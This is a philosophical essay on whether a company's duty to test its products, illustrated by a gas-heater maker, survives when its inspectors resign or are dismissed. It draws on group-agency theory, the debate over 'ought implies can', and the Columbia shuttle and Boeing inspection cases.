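The second premise hardly seems to need a defence, since a company still owes payment on an invoice after the buyer who placed the order has retired. But it is not obvious why the obligation survives. Philosophers have long asked whether the Ship of Theseus remained the same ship after its crew had replaced all its planks, one at a time. A company that has existed for a century raises a similar question, because it has replaced everyone in it, probably several times.

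On one view, a group is just the people in it. Its defenders have ways of explaining how a group can change its members, but Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, rejects this view for companies and other organised groups, partly because it has odd implications about what might have been. If a band's name stands for whichever people are in it, then ABBA would have been Boney M had its members been the members of Boney M.

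Kallestrup prefers the philosopher Katherine Ritchie's view that an organised group is a structure of connected roles that people occupy. Different people can occupy the same roles at different times, and Ritchie thinks the group can also survive some changes to the roles themselves. Simion similarly points out that "the jury" and "the jurors" refer to the same people, but the rule against considering hearsay binds them only as a jury. If the same people can make up two groups with different duties, we can't identify a group just by listing its members.

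This explains how a duty can stay the same while the people who must act on it change. Collins says that her university's duty to sell its fossil-fuel investments continues as members join and leave, though each change in membership affects how many people have duties as a result and what those duties are. The heater company needed one inspector when it made fifty heaters a year and twelve when it made fifty thousand, but its duty to test them did not change.

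Diamantis has a more demanding test of corporate identity. He asks when the company a court punishes is still the one that committed the crime. He distinguishes accidental traits, which a company can lose while remaining the same company, from essential ones, which it can't, and uses psychology to help tell them apart. In one study, people read about a school in Nazi Germany that got new administrators. Some read that it went on teaching Nazi ideology, others that it switched to ordinary subjects. The researchers found that people are more likely to think a group has lost its identity if it drops the bad trait that defined it.

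Diamantis concludes that the essential feature of a criminal company is whatever caused its crime, such as a bad culture or a gap in its compliance procedures. He calls this its criminal essence. New managers or shareholders don't usually remove it. He cites research suggesting that newcomers adapt to an organisation's rules and habits, so turnover seldom changes how it behaves, though replacing a large group of employees at once might.

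Suppose the heater company abolishes its inspections and commits a crime by shipping a leaking batch. On Diamantis's theory, it remains the company that committed the crime as long as it has no inspections, no matter who joins or leaves. If it builds a proper inspection unit, it becomes a different company for the purposes of punishment, and nobody may punish it for the crime. Diamantis accepts this result, pointing out that we give some weight to a person's claim that they are no longer the irresponsible youth who did the damage.

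This may be a reasonable way to decide whom to punish, but it would work badly for deciding who owes an inspection. If hiring twelve inspectors to carry out its duty to the cafés turned the heater company into a different company, the hiring would end the duty. Diamantis limits his theory to criminal law and says that other contexts may need another, so he needn't disagree. For a company to keep its duties, it seems enough that it still makes decisions by procedures that developed from its old ones, and still holds the assets and contracts it acquired under them. Mergers and spin-offs are harder, because two companies may each have a good claim to be the old one, and the law has its own rules about who inherits the liabilities.

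The same psychological research found that people think a nation has lost its identity if it gives up its egalitarian policies. So after the heater company closed the test room, its customers might well say that it was no longer the company they used to buy from, but they would still send it their complaints.

### When the missing unit was part of the agent

The second premise is hardest to defend if the inspectors were part of what made the company an agent. If French is right that a company is an agent because of its decision structure, the managers remove part of what makes it an agent when they abolish the inspection unit and the rule that a release needs test results. If they remove enough of that structure, there may be no agent left to owe anything.

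For most companies the worry is exaggerated. Without its inspection unit, the heater company has lost one way of finding things out, but it still borrows money, sets prices, hires staff and remembers what it decided last month. Similarly, someone who goes blind is still the same person and owes the same debts, though they have a new reason not to drive.

The case is less clear for a laboratory that only certifies other firms' heaters. If it dismisses every tester and keeps just a manager and a receptionist, one might doubt that it still exists as an agent, even if it is still registered. If it has no procedure left for issuing certificates, it issues none, so it can't break a duty to test before certifying. If it still issues certificates, it still has a procedure for producing them, and an organisation with enough structure to certify a heater has enough structure to owe a test first. Abolishing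 the testing unit therefore can't release the laboratory from this conditional duty, though it might release it from an unconditional duty to test if so little remained that the laboratory was no longer an agent.

A company's moral agency may be easier to destroy than its agency, because Collins holds that moral agency depends on procedures that mostly respond to moral reasons. If the heater company's managers abolished the inspection unit, the complaints desk and the compliance office, and banned any mention of safety at meetings, the company could still pursue profit coherently while responding to no moral reasons. It would be absurd if this freed the company from its moral duties.

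One reply is that the managers still recognise moral reasons and could quickly lift the ban, so the company has kept the capacity and is merely failing to use it. If that reply fails and the company is no longer a moral agent, we return to the sceptic's view that the duty falls on the managers, who certainly are moral agents. Customers then have a complaint against the managers instead of the company, so the plan does little to help the people behind it escape responsibility.

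### What the duty rests on

The third premise is true of most familiar duties. A borrower owes money until she repays it or the lender forgives the debt, and in both cases the ground of the duty has gone. Anyone who thinks there can be no duty to do the impossible will want to add the condition that the bearer is able to do what the duty requires.

Even without that addition, the premise allows some duties to end when a member of staff leaves, because a duty can be based on a fact about a particular person. If the company promised a customer that its chief inspector would personally check her heater, no one else's inspection would keep that promise. A duty can also be based on ability, as when a doctor on an aeroplane has a duty to help a sick passenger that passengers without medical training don't have. If the heater company had to test its heaters only because it employed people who could,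 the duty would end when they left.

The duty to test came first, and the company hired inspectors because it was going to sell heaters that could kill people. Biebel's retired inspector has the skills but no duty to test anything, which also suggests that this duty doesn't come from having the skills. Simion and colleagues trace duties like this to a group's social role. They think the norms of the role require the group to investigate certain questions, and that the group should therefore have the evidence it would have found. The heater company's role is to supply heaters to the public, which it keeps when its inspectors resign but would lose if it switched to selling garden furniture.

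### Who must act when the post is vacant

People who argue about whether the company or its staff are responsible often have something to gain from the answer. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, takes two examples from Lackey's work. Volkswagen blamed "a couple of software engineers" for its cars' deceptive results in emissions tests. National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, instead accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame. A good account of the duty to inspect should make both moves difficult.

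Collins gives duties to the company and its members together. The members' duties to use their roles, which she calls membership duties, come in two stages. Members must first get the group to assign roles that would together be enough to do the job in most of the likely circumstances, and then use those roles to do it. The heater company's staff were at the second stage while the test room was fully staffed, but they are back at the first now that the inspectors' posts are vacant or abolished.

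Each person's duty depends on what their role lets them do. The production manager can stop signing releases and ask for permission to hire. The finance director can find the money. An accountant who sees that the company has stopped buying test gas can ask why. The van driver may only have to check that there is nothing she needs to do, which Collins expressly allows. In the split case, the twelve former inspectors know better than anyone what the company has stopped doing, so they have a duty to tell the managers.

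Membership duties are also limited to actions that use the member's role. Collins imagines that her university will sell its fossil-fuel investments only if a rival does, and that she could persuade the rival's head by promising to wreck her own university's student ratings with terrible teaching. She might have a duty to do that, but it wouldn't be a membership duty, because she would be betraying her role. By the same reasoning, an accountant who slashes the tyres of the heater company's vans may be doing the right thing, but he is not acting as a member of the company.

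Collins rejects the simpler idea that members only have to do their jobs, because the people with the most power over a group, such as a prime minister, often have the vaguest job descriptions. Her view also helps with the problem that abolished posts cause for Silva's account of justified group belief. If every remaining member has a duty that comes from the company's duty, the managers can't remove it by reorganising the company, and closing the test room gives them more to do.

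Collins lists several ways in which a company's failure can be traced to its members. Some members neglect their duties or break them on purpose. Others fail earlier, by setting up the company without back-up roles or recruiting too few people. If all twelve of a heater company's inspectors leave in one week and it has no outside laboratory on call, the fault may lie with a founder who never planned for this. Collins accepts that nobody can plan for everything, but it is not unusual for several people to leave for a competitor.

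Members can also fail because of a reasonable mistake. In Collins's example, Starbucks has a duty to see that its coffee growers earn a decent wage. Sam, an executive there, does nothing because she reasonably but wrongly thinks either that her colleagues won't do their part or that Ellie, a very competent colleague, will manage it alone. Similarly, the heater company's accountant could easily assume that the production manager has arranged for testing, while the production manager assumes that the board would refuse to pay for it.

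The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith would say that people in Sam's position have met their duty, because she thinks each member's duty is to do their bit or reasonably believe that it would be pointless. Collins thinks they have failed but have an excuse. She compares them to someone who leaves a toddler to drown because he reasonably but wrongly believes that he would drown too if he attempted a rescue. We don't blame him, but we don't think he has done all he should. Collins is more convincing here, partly because she thinks a failure often creates further duties, such as finding out whose beliefs were wrong and changing the procedures that allowed the mistake. If the accountant and the production manager had done everything they owed, it would be harder to explain why these further duties fall to them in particular.

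### A board that knows nothing

Membership duties give little protection if the remaining members don't know that anything is wrong, and a company can keep them from knowing. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, imagines a tobacco company whose directors know that smoking is harmful. They enlarge the board and fill it with people who have never heard about the harm, until those who know are a small minority. If too many informed directors remain, some take a bonus and step down.

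On Lackey's account, a group believes what enough of its operative members coherently believe, so the company now sincerely believes that smoking is harmless. It may not be lying when it tells the public so. Nagel says the company is no less responsible than before, because it used its powers to make itself ignorant. She also suspects that the new belief might count as justified under Lackey's conditions, especially if the company selected or trained the newcomers to be sceptical of bad news. In the 1950s the American tobacco industry paid for a vast number of small studies of smoking and health, and heavily publicised the few that happened to favour it. A new director who had read only those few might have quite good reasons to believe that smoking is harmless.

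The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a tobacco board that sets up its procedures so that it never has to take a position on the harm. He says the "epistemic structures and procedures it's put in place are inadequate" for giving the company beliefs that will keep its customers safe. Nagel thinks the same is true of the packed board. She adds that a company can be responsible even if its ignorance isn't wilful, since legal scholars have argued that reckless ignorance can be enough.

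Pettigrew's diagnosis is useful because the fault he identifies remains after the people who caused it have left. Suppose the directors who packed the board have all retired, and nobody still at the company has any guilty knowledge. The company still has no reliable way to learn that its product is dangerous. An outsider could point to that defect now, and the new directors could start to fix it. The new directors have an excuse only until something gives them a reason to ask about it. At a heater company that wouldn't take long, because a director who knows that gas can kill has a reason to ask who tests the heaters.

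Hyska describes an easier way to get a similar result. A reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. The spokesperson doesn't know and guesses that it is. The board has seen confidential tests showing that it isn't. In one version, an executive has kept her uninformed on purpose, so that nobody can say the company meant to deceive. After splitting up its inspectors, the heater company could do the same by letting a press officer who has never met any of them announce that the heaters are safe.

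These schemes work by controlling who believes what, which makes it harder to convict the company of lying. They don't get round a duty to test a product before declaring it safe, because that duty doesn't depend on what the directors or the press officer believed. Someone only has to check whether the company tested the product before making the declaration.

### When everyone has left

In all these cases, somebody is still there who can raise the matter, even if they don't yet know that they should. The empty company has only a bank account and a warehouse of untested heaters, so nobody is left to raise it.

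The company remains a legal person until the law dissolves it. It is much harder to argue that the company is still a group agent. On Kallestrup's account, an organised group needs people who occupy its roles and intend to act together, and the company has only a description of the roles. Collins's solution would require members to create new roles, and the company has no members left.

The company may not be empty if it still has shareholders. They don't test heaters or run meetings, but they can usually vote to appoint directors, which gives them a role in the company's decisions. If shareholders count as members, Collins's first stage applies to them, and they have a duty to appoint someone who can deal with the warehouse. The company would then be more like a person under anaesthetic, who keeps her duties because she is going to wake up. If the last shareholder has died without heirs,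 no members are left to revive the company, and the second premise is true of the legal person but false of the moral agent.

The conditional duty then has no moral bearer, but nobody is breaking it, because no one is left to declare the heaters safe. The heaters become dangerous again only if someone takes them out of the warehouse. A creditor who seizes them and sells them to a shop is putting them on the market, which gives him his own duty to test them.

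The cafés are worse off. Their heaters are already running, November is coming, and the organisation that promised inspections can no longer do anything. The cafés may have a legal claim on its bank account, but that won't protect anyone from carbon monoxide. If anyone has failed them morally, it is the people who walked out. The last director still held her post until she left, and she should have used it to warn the cafés that no inspector would be coming.

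## Whether a company can owe an inspection it is no longer able to carry out

A heater company with an empty test room cannot test a heater today, and it seems unfair to say that it must. Someone who thinks the duty ended when the inspectors left can argue as follows:

1. An agent ought to do something only if it can do it.
2. A company can inspect its products only through members who are able to inspect them.
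3. Once the inspectors have gone, the company has no such members.
4. So the company cannot inspect its products, and has no duty to.

The first premise is that "ought" implies "can". Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, trace this principle to Cicero and quote Kant's version, "Duty commands nothing but what we can do." In Yishai Cohen's version, if an agent ought to do something at a given time, the agent can do it at that time.

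One argument for the principle is that it explains why we can't rationally deliberate about doing the impossible. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) takes this argument from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A manager deciding what to do on Monday, for example, can't use advice to get a batch tested by people who no longer work there. In *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019) reject several of the philosopher Bart Streumer's arguments for the principle, including one based on deliberation.

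Stephanie Collins accepts the principle and applies it to groups, which helps the objector. She imagines that running 100 kilometres today would be highly valuable. Her lungs can't sustain that, and she can't train them in time, so she thinks she never has a duty to run that far. She concludes more generally that a whole has no duty to do anything that depends on something impossible for its parts. The objector only has to substitute inspectors for lungs to make the same argument about a company.

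### What a company is able to do

Whether the company can inspect depends on what ability requires. Collins assumes that an agent can do something only if it is sufficiently likely to succeed when it tries. She doesn't say exactly how likely, but when she discusses the roles a group should set up, she says they should be enough to do the job in a high proportion of likely futures, and that the proportion depends on how important the duty is.

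A group's abilities depend on how its members coordinate as well as on what each can do. Without a plan, her lifeguards would almost surely fail in their rescue, because none would know which part the others were going to do. The twelve former inspectors would face a similar problem if they had left for twelve different employers. In the split case, they still work for the same company, and its managers can tell them when to meet and who does what. So the company can still test a batch, although none of the twelve could arrange it alone.

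A company can also lose the ability to test before it loses its last inspector. Schwenkenbecher distinguishes tasks that need everyone who is available from tasks that need only some of them. Two friends can't meet at a café if one of them doesn't know where it is, but a choir can usually perform without one of its altos. If it takes two people to test a heater, a company with twelve inspectors can still test after one leaves, but a company with only two can't.

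The company doesn't need to have inspectors now to be able to inspect later. Being able to hire an inspector doesn't make it able to inspect today, just as someone who could take violin lessons can't yet play the violin. But the runner had no duty partly because she had no time to train, and she might well be able to run 100 kilometres next year.

Suppose that if the heater company tried to hire inspectors, it would have a 1% chance of testing a batch by Friday, a 40% chance within a month and a 95% chance within three months. It can't test the batch by Friday, but it can within three months. Most batches have no deadline, because the company can leave them in the warehouse until somebody tests them. But the cafés' heaters do have a deadline. If the company promised to inspect them every November and its inspectors leave in late October, it may have no realistic chance of finding replacements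 in time.

The company might not have to hire new staff. The second premise is that a company can inspect only through its members, and a contractor's staff are not members. If a contractor's test can count as the company's inspection, that premise is false, and the company needs only someone with the authority to order the test and the money to pay for it.

### When the contractor costs too much

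Suppose two heater companies have each lost all twelve inspectors. One finds a laboratory that will test its heaters for $60,000 a batch, but the other can't find one that charges less than $120,000. On the figures used earlier, testing a batch avoids $90,000 of expected harm. The first company should therefore buy the test, because it avoids $30,000 more in harm than it costs, while for the second company the test costs $30,000 more than the harm it avoids.

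If the second company has $120,000, it can't appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", because it can buy the test. It could instead object to the price, arguing that a test at this price is worth buying only if the chance of a faulty valve is above about 2.7%, and the chance is only 2%. It could then conclude that it has done all the checking worth doing, even though it has done none, and may declare the batch safe.

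That can't be right, because the heaters don't become safer when the laboratory raises its prices. The argument covers only testing the batch and shipping it untested, but the company could also keep it in the warehouse. Shipping it untested exposes customers to $100,000 of expected harm, whereas keeping it back exposes them to none and costs the company its profit. If the profit would be $70,000, keeping the batch back is better even if we simply add up everyone's gains and losses. If it would be $150,000, shipping comes out $50,000 ahead, but only because the company profits by imposing a risk on customers who don't know about it, and most people would want a better justification for doing that.

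Even someone who thinks the company may ship the batch should agree that it may not declare the batch inspected. Nobody inspected it, so the declaration would be false. It would also mislead customers about the danger, because the chance of a faulty valve is about 0.2% after a pass but still 2% for this batch. Calling the batch "safe" would mislead them in the same way if they expect the company to test a batch before calling it that. The company could honestly sell the batch, marked as untested, to a manufacturer with its own test room, or keep it until it finds a cheaper laboratory.

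### Keeping the batch back

The conditional duty, "inspect, or do not declare the product safe", survives the objection even if no laboratory will test the heaters. An agent can meet a duty to do one of two things if it can do at least one of them, and a company can always refrain from declaring a batch safe. So even if "ought" implies "can", being unable to inspect doesn't release the company from this duty. Losing the inspectors makes the duty more restrictive, because the company used to have two ways of meeting it and now has only one.

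Customers could demand that the company not sell them untested heaters from new batches as safe ones, and they can still demand that. The objector may say that this changes the subject, since the argument was meant to show that the company has no duty to inspect. But the company never had an unconditional duty to inspect new batches.

The company can still leave the batches where they are, even if stopping heater sales for three months would bankrupt it. If the duty lapsed whenever keeping it threatened the business, customers would have the least protection from companies in financial trouble, which have the strongest motive to skip the tests.

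The case is harder when keeping the heaters back is itself dangerous. Suppose a hospital loses its heating in a blizzard and the company has the only portable heaters within reach. A 2% chance that the batch contains a faulty valve may threaten the patients much less than the cold does. The company should probably hand the heaters over, but it doesn't have to declare them safe. It can say that nobody has tested them and send carbon monoxide alarms with them.

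None of this helps the cafés, because the company promised them an inspection. It should ask them to switch off their heaters until someone is available, but that would not fulfil the promise. If the company really can't get anyone to the cafés by the end of November, the only question is whether that cancels its duty to inspect.

### Inability of one's own making

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has criticised the principle that "ought" implies "can" since the 1980s. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, discusses a man called Adams who promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon. The restaurant is thirty minutes' drive away. Adams decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to get there by noon.

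If inability always cancels a duty, Adams has released himself from his promise by staying at home, and anyone could get out of a promise by making it impossible to keep. A company seems to be trying to escape its duty in this way if it dismisses its inspectors in October to save money and then tells the cafés that it has nobody to send in November.

The objector has a good answer to this. Adams wronged Brown at 11:30, when he could still have set off and didn't. By 11:45 he is no longer obliged to be at the restaurant at noon, but he ought to ring Brown, apologise and suggest another day. On this view, Adams broke the old duty, which then lapsed, and a new duty to repair the damage took its place. Similarly, the heater company wronged the cafés in October. It now owes them a warning and some compensation, and it should start hiring.

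Collins handles self-caused inability in much the same way. If a group's own earlier decision keeps it from doing what would be best, she asks whether anyone failed in a duty when that decision was made. She adds that duties to put things right can arise even if nobody failed. In her example, a group's members deliberate as well as they can but come to believe that it is permissible to eat people. She thinks the group had no duty to avoid that belief, but its members and outsiders may still have duties to reform or disband the group, simply because it would be good to stop what it is doing.

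Whether the old duty persists or a duty to repair has replaced it, the managers should often take the same first steps, such as warning the cafés, ringing round the laboratories and advertising for inspectors. The two views differ about what would be enough. A refund and some carbon monoxide alarms might settle the matter if the old duty has gone. But if it persists, the company still owes the cafés an inspection and has to carry it out as soon as it can, unless they agree to accept something else.

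The views also differ about when the company did wrong. Suppose new managers take over on 1 November and, despite their best efforts, can't get anyone to the cafés that month. If the old duty persists, the company breaks its promise under the new managers, who have an excuse, though the company may not. If the duty lapsed in October, the company did wrong only under the old managers, and the new ones are left to make up for it.

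If the company unexpectedly finds a qualified inspector on 28 November, surely it should send her to the cafés, even if it has already offered them a refund. This is a problem for the objector's view. The objector could say that the duty revives when the company can fulfil it again, but a duty that disappears and reappears whenever the staff list changes is hard to tell apart from one that was there all along and that the company was sometimes excused from fulfilling.

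The objector also has to make the duty to repair demanding enough. If inspecting the cafés' heaters would have cost $30,000 and compensation costs $10,000, the company saves $20,000 by making itself unable to inspect. To remove that incentive, the duty to repair must cost the company at least as much as the inspection would have, and it should protect the people sitting next to the heaters at least as well. A duty that met both conditions would differ very little in practice from the duty to inspect.

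### What people say about impossible duties

Philosophers on both sides claim that their view fits the ordinary meaning of "ought". Buckwalter and Turri tested this in eight experiments with participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport. Half read that a serious car accident had left him physically unable to go, and half that depression had made him psychologically unable. They then chose one of four statements about whether he was obligated to collect Brown and whether he was able to. In the accident version, 80% chose the statement that he was obligated but not able. Results were similar for other stories.

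Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the participants had simply picked the best summary of the story, in which Walter has an obligation and then becomes unable to fulfil it. They gave the same story to 123 people and varied the wording of the options. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". Mentioning the inability before the obligation reduced the figure to 47.5%. Only 5% chose "obligated" when the options were that he was obligated "even if" he was not able or not obligated "because" he was not able.

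In a second study, with 43 people, they asked participants what they had meant. Of the 31 who chose "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter really was unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still under the obligation after the accident. Kurthy and colleagues then ran four of the earlier stories again, with small changes and clearer questions. The results were very different:

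| Story | Duty remains, according to participants in Buckwalter and Turri | Duty remains, according to participants in Kurthy and colleagues | Participants in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter cannot collect his friend after a car accident | 80% | under 1% | 127 |
| A paralysed playground safety worker cannot clear up broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% | 86 |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% | 42 |
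| A paralysed man cannot save a drowning child | 88% | 27% | 41 |

Participants in the later studies also had to explain their answers, and many who said the duty remained seem to have had a different duty in mind. Some thought the safety worker should warn the children, or that the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers. About half of those who said the paralysed man still had to save the child seem to have thought he was frozen with fear and could overcome it. The only person who said Walter was still obligated explained that "notice should be sent and a proxy should be appointed". That would be good advice for a company without inspectors, but it concerns what the company can still do.

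Other participants referred to the person's job, saying for example that the glass was still the safety worker's responsibility. Kurthy and colleagues suggest that these people may have meant the duties that normally go with a role, rather than what this particular man had to do while he was paralysed. The statement that a heater manufacturer must inspect its heaters is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that inspection is part of a manufacturer's job, which is true even if the manufacturer has no inspectors, or that this particular company must inspect its heaters this week.

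None of the people in these four stories made themselves unable to act, so the stories resemble the mass resignation more than the dismissal. Adams did, and Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) asked people about him in the first of three experiments in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*. Each participant read two versions of the story, one in which he deliberately stays at home and one in which he sets off on time but his car breaks down. They rated how far they agreed, on a scale from −50 to 50, that at 11:45 it was still true that he ought to meet Brown at noon. When Adams had stayed at home, 60% agreed. When his car had broken down, 68% disagreed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the study's authors, accepts that many people find it unfair to say that someone ought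 to do the impossible, but thinks that this is "the way morality is".

The second experiment used only a story about a breakdown. Among the participants who accepted that the character couldn't keep his promise, those who blamed him more were somewhat more likely to say that he ought to keep it (a correlation of 0.24). How firmly they denied that he could keep it was almost unrelated to whether they said he ought to (0.07). In the third experiment, participants read a new story about someone who had deliberately made himself unable to act, and 50% said that he still ought to.

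Chituc and colleagues conclude that blame affects what people say someone ought to do, but ability does not. But when Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the data from the third experiment, they found that judgements about what the character ought to do correlated with judgements about both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32). They also think the lunch story may have confused people, because it is odd to make yourself unable to keep a promise to a friend without telling him. They admit, though, that they didn't test any cases of self-caused inability themselves and that such cases may be exceptions to the rule.

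These results count against the view that "ought" implies "can" in the way that "bachelor" implies "male". As Henne and colleagues point out, hardly anyone would accept that Pat is a bachelor but not male. It is much less clear that the results support the claim that the duty persists. A participant who thought Adams had behaved badly at 11:30 could say so only by agreeing that he still ought to be there at noon. It would help to ask the people who agreed whether they meant that Adams still had the duty or that he had already broken it.

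The experiments are compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally. If a manager tells a colleague she ought to test a batch, the colleague will assume she can, because otherwise there would be little point in telling her. But a speaker can cancel that assumption without contradiction. One participant in the lunch experiment wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, the first premise of the objection is false, although it would usually be unhelpful to tell a company without inspectors that it ought to inspect something. Moti Mizrahi has also argued against the conversational reading, so the principle's critics don't agree on what should replace it.

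*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* suggests that the principle may be true in some contexts and false in others. That would fit the heater company's case. It makes sense for the managers to consider only what they can do when they are deciding what to do next. But a café owner who asks in December whether the company did what it should have done doesn't have to consider only what was still possible in late November.

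Since the dispute is unresolved, it would be unwise to make the duty to inspect depend on the principle being false. The conditional duty doesn't depend on that, and the plain duty depends on it only once the company has no way left to get the inspection done.

### Resignation and dismissal

A company's duty to test new batches doesn't depend on why its inspectors left. It may not declare a batch safe until someone has tested it, and if the first laboratory charges $60,000, the company should usually pay. A company that dismissed its inspectors to save the $20,000 that each inspection cost has little reason to complain about now paying three times as much. One whose inspectors resigned has had worse luck, but it owes its customers the same test.

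The reason the inspectors left matters more for the cafés. If all twelve resign in late October, the company should warn the cafés immediately, ask them to switch off their heaters and try every laboratory it can find. If nobody can come by the end of November, the company has a good excuse. It seems best to say that it has broken its promise without being to blame, because it should still provide the inspection in December if it can. Anyone who says the duty lapsed must still explain why a December inspection would be the obvious way to make up for missing the one in November.

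If the managers dismissed the inspectors to save money, the company has no such excuse. The managers knew about the cafés and could have kept two inspectors until the end of November. So the company did wrong, whether we say it broke its promise in October or in November. It should also accept a higher cost to put things right. Suppose the only available laboratory charges five times the normal rate for urgent work. A company whose inspectors had resigned might reasonably offer the cafés a refund and a later date. The company that dismissed them should pay the laboratory, because it created the need for an emergency inspection by trying to save on wages.

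Who ended the employment is only a rough guide to who caused the company's inability to inspect. If the inspectors resign because managers keep overruling their test results, or after warning for a year that they would leave unless their pay improved, the company has largely brought the loss on itself. But if it dismisses all twelve for inventing results and books a laboratory to take over on Monday, and the laboratory burns down on Sunday, it is in much the same position as a company whose inspectors resigned unexpectedly.

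## When other staff, contractors or software take over the inspecting

A heater company's duty to test its heaters can outlast its twelve inspectors because the company owes a test, whoever carries it out. An outside laboratory or newly trained staff could fulfil the duty just as well. But merely giving someone the job doesn't fulfil it. If the managers ask the van driver to tick a box for each batch, the company will have complete records but won't have learned anything about its heaters.

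A company tests a batch first so that it doesn't declare a dangerous one safe. Whoever takes over the testing must therefore be likely to find any fault, and the company must be likely to act on what they find. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed that this takes more than skill.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA knew about the strike, but its managers decided during the flight that it did not endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

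### What a substitute needs

The people who take over must be competent. NASA relied on Boeing engineers to estimate damage from debris, using a model called Crater. Boeing had recently moved this work from a team in Huntington Beach, California, to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would make missions riskier for more than a year, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and its main contractor planned a handover but didn't complete it. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from the old team. The foam that hit Columbia was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, but nobody asked the Huntington Beach team for help.

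Competent people also need access to the product. The engineers assessing the damage to Columbia asked for pictures of it in orbit, but managers refused because they thought the pictures unnecessary. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. A laboratory would have a similar problem if the heater company's production manager chose which heaters to send it.

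People who take over inspections also need time to do the work and explain it. The engineers' briefing on the damage took 40 minutes, even after they had shortened it to fit the schedule, but the managers running the mission spent three minutes on the subject. An accountant trained as an inspector won't find much if they are allowed to test heaters only after finishing the accounts on Friday.

A substitute inspector needs the authority to stop a release. In 2002 a task force told NASA that it had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested giving safety staff one of three "keys" needed for a launch. NASA's managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board found this was not true in practice.

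Inspection depends partly on authority. A company that finds leaks in a single batch and ships it anyway has still inspected that batch, but if its managers have decided to release every batch whatever the test results, they have made their judgement before anyone tests anything. NASA came close to this, because the programme's leaders had decided that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem long before the engineers began their analysis.

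Inspectors' independence from the people who want the release matters for a similar reason. NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center worked for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. At the Kennedy Space Center, managers discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix it instead. Between October 2000 and March 2003 the inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or 0.014%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this rate implausibly low, but did not think the inspection problems had caused the accident.

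Finally, someone must combine what the separate inspectors find. From 2001 NASA no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards to the shuttle as a whole, only to its separate systems, and no office was responsible for combining the results. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had classed as anomalies, which hid how common foam strikes were. Someone at the heater company likewise has to match purchasing's warning about some valves with design's list of the batches that used them.

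How strictly these conditions apply depends on the organisation and the stakes. A woman who makes and sells five heaters a year from her garage can't inspect them independently, but she can still test them properly. Independence matters more when the pressure to release a product is strong enough that an honest inspector might give in.

### Handing the work to a contractor

NASA's experience also shows that a company that hires a contractor must keep people who can judge the contractor's work. In 1996 NASA began to hand most of the running of the shuttle, including much of the responsibility for safety, to a single contractor. The Kennedy Space Center cut the government's mandatory inspections by more than 80%. The Marshall Space Flight Center cut its own from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, and its contractors' inspections fell from 821,000 to 461,000. NASA also lost many of the engineers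 who could have assessed what the contractor did.

The damage took time to appear. An advisory panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking greater risks. If the heater company sends its batches to a laboratory, it should therefore keep someone who can tell a good test report from a bad one, and it shouldn't treat a trouble-free first year as strong evidence that the arrangement is safe.

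Contractors can also be better than an in-house team. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, has its own laboratories and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board reports that 2.9% of the launches the corporation checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The comparison probably makes the corporation look better than it is, because the rockets and customers differed and the figures came from a briefing at one of its own forums. But the arrangement meets most of the conditions that NASA's did not meet.

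### Boeing's plan to do without inspections

A company can also argue that it no longer needs some inspections. Gates (2019), in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*, reported that Boeing planned to cut up to 900 quality inspector posts over two years. It had more than 3,000 inspectors, according to GeekWire. The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* reported that about 450 inspectors would transfer to other jobs in 2019 and another 450 the next year. Boeing confirmed the plan but not the figures.

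Boeing wanted to prevent faults instead of having a second person look for them, so it redesigned parts to make them easier to assemble correctly and gave its mechanics better tools. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* gives the example of a device for joining the 787's wing to its body. Boeing considered the device accurate enough to make an inspection unnecessary.

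This is acceptable in principle. Suppose a new tool lowers the chance of a faulty valve in a batch of heaters from 2% to 0.3%. An inspection that costs $20,000 would then prevent only $13,500 of expected harm, so the company could reasonably stop inspecting for that fault.

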